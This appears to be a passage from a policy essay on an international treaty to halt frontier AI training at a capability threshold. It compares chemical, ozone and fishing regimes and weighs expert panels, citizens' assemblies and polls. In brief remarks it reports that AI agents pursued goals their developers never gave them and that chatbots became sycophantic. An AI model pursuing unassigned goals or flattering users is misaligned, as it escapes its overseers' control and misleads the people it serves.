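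They needed that rule for endosulfan, an insecticide that the European Community proposed for international control in 2007. India was the largest producer, and its expert objected throughout. The criterion for build-up in animals is a concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water, and the values for endosulfan in fish were mostly around 1,000 to 3,000. But the criteria also allow other evidence, and researchers had found endosulfan in Arctic animals. The committee voted to proceed, and in October 2010 it recommended a ban. Governments adopted the ban by consensus in 2011, after India secured temporary exemptions for a list of crops and pests.

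The "other evidence" clause let the committee catch a chemical that the main test missed, but it also gave India a reasonable complaint that the committee had changed the standard. A halt panel that could consider only a numerical threshold would have had to rule that the threshold had not been met.

| Chemical | Proposed | Listed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endosulfan | 2007 | 2011 | 4 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, used in metalworking and plastics | 2006 | 2017 | 11 |
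| PFOA, used in making non-stick coatings | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide | 2021 | 2025 | 4 |

A listing normally takes effect about a year later. If AI time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, they would double twelve times in the four years that a typical listing takes, so a halt agreement could copy the stages but would have to move through them faster.

Under the Stockholm Convention, governments make the final decision on listing a chemical and can pass a listing by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. Countries can still opt out by written notice within a year, and some, including India, are bound only by listings they ratify. Even so, the ability to vote seems to matter. A sister treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, doesn't ban listed chemicals but requires exporters to get a country's informed consent before shipping them there. A similar committee recommended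 listing chrysotile asbestos in time for the treaty's 2006 conference, but listings require consensus, and a few countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have blocked this one ever since.

### The ozone panels

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These gases, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. The governments also promised to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. Today one panel covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss, and a third the technology and costs of replacing the chemicals.

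The Montreal Protocol's expert panels published their first reports in 1989. The next year governments replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for rich countries. They later added other chemicals and, in 2016, a group of greenhouse gases that had served as substitutes. Governments chose each schedule. The panels described what the possible schedules would do to the ozone layer and which replacements were ready, but they never ruled that anybody had crossed a threshold.

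Several features of the treaty made the advice easier to act on. Governments can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers with a two-thirds vote, though in practice they have reached consensus. The change binds every member without a new round of ratification. Since the early 1990s, rich countries have paid into a fund that covers the extra costs of poorer ones. Members may not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join.

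The industry was also small, and DuPont, the biggest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In early March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut. That month a NASA-led group of over a hundred scientists reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The finding had no legal force. But DuPont was already working on substitutes and could expect to sell them, so the episode is only limited evidence that a scientific finding alone can change what a company does.

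Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although production should have stopped by then. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Researchers caught the breach by sampling the air, but outsiders have no comparable way to tell what AI models are being trained in a data centre.

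### Fishing quotas

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), founded in 1902, advises governments around the north-east Atlantic on how much fish they can safely catch. Each year its scientists estimate the size of a stock and calculate a catch for the next year. EU fisheries ministers then set the legal limits, traditionally at talks in December.

Griffin Carpenter and colleagues compared EU fishing limits with the scientific advice for 2001 to 2015 in a 2016 paper in *Marine Policy*. Ministers exceeded the advice in about seven out of ten cases, by 20% on average. The average excess shrank from 33% to 7% over the period, but the share of limits above the advice did not fall. Later counts by the New Economics Foundation, the British think tank where Carpenter worked, suggest that the share had dropped below half by about 2020, the EU's legal deadline for fishing every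 stock sustainably.

Some of the excess is defensible because boats often catch several species together, and a zero quota for a depleted one could close a fishery for healthy ones. But each minister also faces pressure from fishing communities at home that want a larger quota this year, while the damage from overfishing comes later and affects every country. Voters could hardly tell which minister had pushed for what, because the EU Council did not publish documents from these talks as they were happening, which the European Ombudsman ruled in 2020 it should have done.

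Two other stocks suggest that governments follow a panel's figure more closely when they have agreed how to apply it. The countries that fish for north-east Atlantic mackerel generally accept the ICES figure as the total, but cannot agree how to share it. Each sets its own quota, and in recent years the quotas have added up to around 40% more than the total. For Barents Sea cod, Norway and Russia adopted a rule in 2002 that converts the estimated size of the stock into a quota. They have mostly followed it, and the stock reached record levels around 2013, helped by warmer water. For 2025, however, they set the quota about 9% above their scientists' advice.

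### What a halt could borrow

| Condition | Pollutants | Ozone | EU fishing quotas | Halt in AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence agreed beforehand | Partly: listing brings a ban, but governments vote on the listing | Partly: fixed reviews and binding adjustments | Rarely | Yes, by definition |
| Duty to answer publicly | Written notice to opt out | Decisions at recorded meetings | Weak | Only if the agreement creates one |
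| Affordable compliance | Usually, with exemptions | Yes | Not for many fleets | Doubtful |
| Few actors to persuade | Varies by chemical | Yes | Few ministers, thousands of boats | Yes |

Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since the ozone treaty met most of them at once. They do suggest where a halt would be strong or weak.

The main strength of a conditional halt is that the parties agree on the consequence beforehand. Ministers who set fishing quotas after seeing the scientific advice tend to exceed it, whereas Norway and Russia mostly kept to a cod quota rule they had already accepted. But both countries give up some fish under that rule every year, so they get regular practice in keeping it. A halt might never have happened before it was due, and the government that had to enforce it might not be the one that agreed to it.

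**A duty to answer publicly** would be easy to add to a halt agreement, which could give governments a week to publish what they have done about a ruling. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation has to reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board says that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, although it presumably avoids proposing things that nobody would do. But the duty relies on governments being embarrassed to ignore a ruling. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel, and an American government might readily explain why it was ignoring such a body.

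**Affordable compliance** is the hardest to arrange. CFC makers had years of notice and could sell substitutes. A developer under a halt has no substitute for a more capable model, and its fixed costs continue. The AI Act allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about eleven days of sales, for a provider that refuses a measure under Article 93. A company that expected a halt to cost it more than that might prefer to pay, unless the regulator could fine it again or bar it from the market.

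States could lower the cost of a halt by letting developers go on selling finished models. They could also stop every frontier developer at once, so that none lost ground to a rival. American CFC makers came to prefer a treaty to rules that bound only them for the same reason. Finally, states could set a first, lower threshold to warn companies to prepare before they committed money to the next run. On the current trend, models take about four months to go from 12 hours to 24.

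A halt would depend on only a few companies and governments. Virkkunen said that the AI Office sent its safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including Chinese ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Ten companies are far easier to monitor than thousands of fishing boats, and most of them are under US or Chinese jurisdiction. But the handful of governments that fish for mackerel still exceed the advised catch every year, because each one's restraint mainly benefits the others. With so few parties, one refusal can be enough to end the halt. If the panel ruled against an American model and the US government declined to act, China would have little reason to stop its own developers, whatever the panel had found.

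## Whether it is legitimate to leave a halt to unelected experts

If the agreement works as its drafters hoped and the panel votes three to two that a model has met the 24-hour trigger, the developer's government enforces the ruling and training stops. Three scientists whom voters did not elect and cannot remove have then, in effect, stopped one of the largest industrial projects in the world.

### Who gains and who loses

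A halt redistributes wealth, power and safety. The developer's shareholders and staff lose money, while competitors that were behind may get time to catch up. Power shifts because governments treat a lead in AI as a strategic asset. Donald Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Everyone is a little safer from a dangerous model, but patients whom a better model might have helped have to wait longer.

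The costs and benefits of a halt would fall on different people. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Two countries would therefore bear most of the direct cost, while the protection would extend to the whole world. The effects are also uneven if the panel fails to notice that a trigger has been crossed, because the developer keeps its profits and everybody else shares the danger.

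People in a democracy expect to be able to vote out whoever makes a decision as large as an AI halt, but expert panel members don't answer to voters. Governments appoint them, which gives voters some indirect influence. Under a nationality cap like the UN panel's, though, American voters would have very little influence over a body whose halts could mostly affect American projects.

The present arrangement isn't democratic either. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set their own thresholds for extra caution, with no common benchmark. In Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the campaign group Eumans objects to AI developing on terms set almost entirely by "a handful of companies and two governments". The lack of democratic control weakens the case for keeping the present arrangement, but it doesn't show that a panel of scientists has a better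 right to decide.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which they are. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to command, and calls the inference that it does the expert/boss fallacy.

A doctor may operate on a patient mainly because the patient consents, and most people have never consented to being governed by experts. Estlund argues that a claim to rule must instead be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, which includes mistaken views but not crazy or vicious ones. Even if the pope knew God's will, governments could not justify coercing atheists by citing Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he knows it. Reasonable people will likewise dispute any list of political experts.

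People may also suspect that the experts share a bias nobody has thought to check for. Estlund raised this worry about educated voters in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), but it applies to AI scientists too, who chose to spend their careers on the technology and may be unusually excited or frightened by it.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He added that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a later critique, argues that the test does not block every form of rule by the knowledgeable.

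*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified as a correction for someone else's unreliability, but only if obeying the expert does not bring back much the same problem. Governments are unreliable judges of their own companies' models, and a halt panel could correct for this. But the same governments choose the panel, so their bias could return through the appointments unless they appoint the members before any case comes up.

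Estlund models legitimate authority on a jury, whose properly conducted verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. He uses the comparison to defend democratic lawmaking, but it also fits a trigger panel rather well. A jury decides whether the defendant broke the law, while others write the law and set the standard of proof. Similarly, a panel that decides only whether a model completes half of its 24-hour tasks makes a modest claim that reasonable people can check. The claim that 24 hours is the right place to stop is much bigger, and Estlund's argument applies mainly to whoever makes it.

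### Lafont's objection to deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to rule by experts even when the experts are right. In *A militant defence of democracy*, a reply to critics of her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) describes it as rule by a minority, which excludes everyone else from decisions they must obey. According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of the book, experts who decide alone skip the work of justifying a policy to the people who must comply with it.

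If voters have never argued about why a model with a long time horizon might be dangerous, a halt will surprise them, and a candidate who promises to end it could do well at the next election.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) does not expect citizens to check everything. Taken literally, her ideal would rule out much of modern government, since people obey thousands of technical rules written by agencies they have never heard of. She separates political, reflective and informational forms of blind deference. Citizens can hardly avoid relying on a panel for information about a test they cannot run, but they do not have to give it the final say on what to do about the result.

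She also accepts that a wrong decision can be legitimate, as long as people have an effective way to reopen it. The review suggested earlier, three months after each ruling, covers only the finding, so a halt agreement would need a separate date for legislatures to reconsider the threshold itself.

### Why democracies delegate

Elected governments often hand decisions to unelected bodies. The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone explained why in his 1990s work on European regulation. Politicians find it hard to make credible long-term promises because they can gain by breaking them just before an election. Handing the policy to an independent body makes the promise credible.

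Majone supported leaving decisions to independent bodies only for policies that make society as a whole better off, and thought elected majorities should decide those that take from one group to give to another. He also wanted independent bodies to have narrow goals set by law, give reasons and answer to courts.

A conditional halt fits the first half of his argument well, because a government would be most tempted to break its promise just when its own company was about to pull ahead. It fits the second half badly, because a few companies would pay to prevent a catastrophe even though everybody may benefit. States could reduce this imbalance by compensating the developer from a common fund if a retest showed a false alarm. Sharing the cost of the panel's mistakes might also make states more careful about the threshold.

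Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England (and not the Tucker who criticised the UN panel's independence), set out stricter conditions in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. He had central banks in mind, and they make a useful comparison:

| Condition | Central bank setting interest rates | Panel ruling on the 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Elected politicians have set a clear goal | Yes, usually a rate of inflation | Yes, if states adopt the long version of the trigger |
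| Outsiders can measure how well the body does | Yes, every month | Partly, since a retest needs the developer's model |
| Society has largely settled what it wants | Mostly, since few people want high inflation | No |
| Politicians would be tempted to break their own promise | Yes, before elections | Yes, when the halt hits their own companies |
| The body's tools are likely to work | Mostly | Unknown, since nobody has tried a halt |
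| The body makes no large choices about who gains and who loses | Disputed | Only if states have settled the threshold and the ruling probability |
| A legislature can hold the body to account | Yes | No, because no legislature covers all the states |

A measurable standard is a weaker check on a halt panel than on a central bank. When a central bank misjudges inflation, the bank and the public find out within a year or two. A halt panel might rule on only one model in several years, which is too few cases to judge its record. Regular practice rulings on older models would help, because the panel could publish its score on them.

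A rise in interest rates also hurts borrowers and helps savers. Defenders of central banks answer that these effects follow from a goal voters accept and roughly even out as rates go up and down. The effects of a halt would not even out, because there are only a few frontier developers and may be only one halt. The panel could meet Tucker's condition only in the narrow sense that somebody else had already made the distributive choice. If the agreement did not set the ruling probability, the panel would be making that choice itself. Even if the agreement did set it, some inductive risk would remain in how members classify borderline runs.

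### A standard for global bodies

Tucker's conditions assume a parliament that can call the body in and change its mandate, and no world parliament exists. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, addressed this in 2006 in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They thought that the consent of states was too weak a test, because many governments don't represent their people, and that global democracy was too demanding. Instead they asked whether:

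- democratic states continue to consent to the institution
- it respects basic human rights
- it does better than any feasible alternative
- it keeps to its own rules and goals
- outsiders get enough information to challenge how it works and what it is for.

A halt panel could fairly easily pass the comparison with alternatives as long as the main alternative is companies judging themselves, but the consent test is harder. The United States, a democracy, voted against appointing the UN panel. China's consent would count for much less under this standard, which favors the consent of democracies, but without China the halt would probably fail. The countries whose consent would make a halt legitimate are therefore somewhat different from those needed to make it work.

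Letting elected bodies decide also has limited reach. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites a recent count of 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, so a parliamentary vote on the threshold would mean little in about half of the world's countries.

### Who is missing from the UN panel's definition

The fifth of Buchanan and Keohane's tests depends partly on how a panel words its findings. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's attempt at neutrality was itself political. He compares its definition of AI with other official ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined". The EU's AI Act still says that people design the systems to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel's preliminary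 report describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and its definition doesn't mention people.

Salvaggio calls this the myth of the "system from nowhere". The panel wrote, for example, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". In his account, companies trained them with human feedback that strengthened the tendency, and executives released them anyway. He fears that other governments will copy the wording and lose sight of who is accountable. He points out that the IPCC is neutral while attributing global warming to human activity, so a panel on AI could likewise attribute AI's problems to the companies.

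He has a good point about the wording, but he goes too far when he attributes a model's lying to the developers' prompts, because the panel's later brief on Hugging Face found agents pursuing a goal their developers had not given them. Developers still built those agents and ran them behind weak barriers, so a report should include both kinds of explanation.

A ruling on the 24-hour trigger could have the same fault if it stated only that "the threshold has been crossed", without identifying anyone. The agreed text could easily include who trained the model and when they decided to continue training.

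### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Some of the scientists on these panels agree that the decisions are not theirs to make. In July, Bengio said that choices about AI's economic effects must be collective and democratic (quoted in Görgen, 2026, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*).

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose that a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. The members of such an assembly are chosen by lot, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Theirs would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies.

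Landemore's main reason comes from game theory. She and Tang argue that the AI race resembles a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag if they all hold their places, but any hunter who doubts the others settles for a hare. Suppose two developers each get 4 if both slow down, a developer that races gets 2 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, its expected payoff is 4q from slowing down and 2 from racing. It should therefore slow down if q is above one half, so anything that raises trust can end the race.

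The two authors say that trust needs verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, but a randomly chosen assembly might.

The main question is whether the game is a stag hunt. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 2 because the winner takes the lead for good. If q is the probability that the other side slows down, racing is then worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q. Slowing down is worth 4q, which is less for every possible q, so no amount of trust makes it worthwhile. A president who believes the winner of the AI race keeps the lead for good sees these payoffs, and no assembly could persuade him to slow down by reassuring him that the other side will.

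Citizens' assemblies have a long record, but most have been advisory. The OECD had counted almost 600 by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. In France, 150 citizens spent about nine months on climate policy and made 149 proposals. Parliament and the government weakened many of them, and in 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Citizens can evidently reach considered views on hard questions, but governments are free to ignore them unless a law or a referendum backs the result.

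The record on AI is thinner. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Meta held a forum on harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people, then two on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Landemore's August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, offers these as proof that the method works. She also says that a similar OpenAI programme, which she advised, fell far short of what the company's reach could support. None of these exercises could bind a company. According to Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025), a permanent global assembly was being set up that year, with climate as its first subject.

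An obvious objection to citizens' assemblies is that they are slow. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow almost fivefold in the nine months that the French convention took. In August, Landemore proposed a three-stage process in response. AI models would first consult very large numbers of people online and produce a draft within months. People would then improve it in online discussions. If time allowed, national assemblies and a global one would revise or replace it.

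The first stage is weak because it would run on platforms owned by the companies that a halt would stop. Landemore concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy and that a few companies would still control the models. She also cites an Economist investigation in which many of 25 leading models were more extreme in their values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. These faults are tolerable in a first draft of broad principles, but a developer should have no part in collecting opinions on where its own training must stop.

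The other common objection to citizens' assemblies is that their members lack the competence to decide. Xiyue (2026) responds to it in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that assemblies are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at reviewing afterwards whether officials stayed within the agreed limits. They are badly placed to diagnose a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Xiyue therefore recommends that officials act in an emergency, within limits an assembly has set beforehand.

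Lafont would still object, because she sees rule by people chosen by lot as another kind of minority rule. The billions who were not chosen would have to defer to strangers. The abstract of a 2015 paper of hers, reproduced in Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020), argues that the general use of small assemblies to shape policy would reduce legitimacy. Ireland largely avoided this problem by giving all voters the final say, but a worldwide referendum is not possible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the research emphasis on lotteries and deliberation for a related reason, and favours focusing instead on the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

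### What surveys say

People seem to want somebody to slow AI down, but surveys say less about who should do it. Hendrix collected five American polls from 2026:

| Poll | Sample | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | What AI companies should do "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
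| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% too quickly |

Quinnipiac found two and a half times as much support for stopping as CBS did in the same month. The pollsters used different methods, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac let respondents choose a stop that would last until somebody had evaluated the systems' safety, which resembles a conditional halt, while CBS offered a plain stop. Support also differed by party in the CBS poll, where 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

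In a Pew Research Center survey of 28,333 adults in 25 countries in early 2025, the median share who trusted their own government to regulate the use of AI effectively was 55%, compared with 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, were thus the least trusted by people elsewhere. Trust in people's own government ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and Americans were almost evenly split.

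Pew's question did not include scientists. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails, but he does not report its sample or wording. That result offers only limited support for a panel, because people who trust experts to design safeguards may not want them to stop an industry.

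### Dividing the work

Most of these objections concern the choice of threshold and the consequences of error more than the finding of fact, so states can meet many of them by having one body set the threshold and another establish the facts. Expert advice often allows for this division. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, recommended on 16 November that high-risk and hard-to-reverse uses of AI face stronger testing while lower-risk uses move faster. Someone accountable still has to decide how much risk is too much.

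| Design | What it answers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Elected bodies set the threshold and the costs of error, and experts rule on the fact | Estlund's objection, and Tucker's condition on distributive choices | Autocracies, and later governments that never agreed |
| A citizens' assembly sets them, and experts rule on the fact | Distrust of companies and governments, and much of the worry about speed and competence | Lafont's objection, and no power over states |
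| Experts rule, and a political body may override them with published reasons | The lack of anybody whom voters can remove | Governments that protect their own companies |

Legislatures could take the first job when they ratify the agreement. But diplomats would probably hand them a finished text, with no chance to change 24 hours to 12. A national assembly could instead debate the numbers before negotiations and give its government a public mandate. *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter on early-warning signs in AI, gives a reason to start early. Experts disagree widely about when new capabilities will arrive, and by the time their effects are plain it may be too late to shape them.

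A citizens' assembly need not write the trigger itself. Kevin Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, though for the written principles that companies train their models to follow rather than for halt triggers. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would get three months of briefing and then select three sets of principles. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to choose one of the three. A government testing centre would evaluate the models and could call the citizens back if advances in AI made their choices outdated.

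Experts could draft several complete halt triggers. One might set 12 hours with a ruling probability of 0.50, and another 24 hours with 0.10. The assembly would hear what each means and choose one. The organisers could set the ruling probability directly by asking each member how many unnecessary halts they would accept to prevent one missed crossing, and using the median answer. Whoever drafts the options still has a good deal of power. Frazier's plan would let the public add an option with 100,000 signatures, and a halt agreement could do the same.

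An override comes after the experts have ruled. Since 1998, the British Treasury has been able to give the Bank of England directions on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but Parliament has to approve them, and no government used the power in its first 25 years. The WHO's arrangement is looser, since the Director-General was able to declare an emergency over mpox against the view of most of his committee, with no parliament to answer to.

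If a halt agreement allows overrides, it should require the political body to say whether it rejects the panel's probability or the ruling probability. If the panel puts the probability of a crossing at 0.53, the ruling probability is 0.50, and the politicians lift the halt without disputing the 0.53, they are claiming that a false alarm is at least 0.53 / 0.47, or about 1.1 times, as bad as a missed crossing. Many people would accept that. If the panel's probability were 0.95, the same override would imply that a false alarm is at least 19 times as bad, and voters could ask why. If the politicians reject the panel's probability, they are disputing a fact, so the case should go back to the panel for a retest.

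The developer's own government should not be able to lift the halt by itself, because that would give it a veto. A two-thirds vote of a council of states, as Morse and colleagues proposed, would be safer, as long as the council could only lift or impose the halt, not change the panel's finding.
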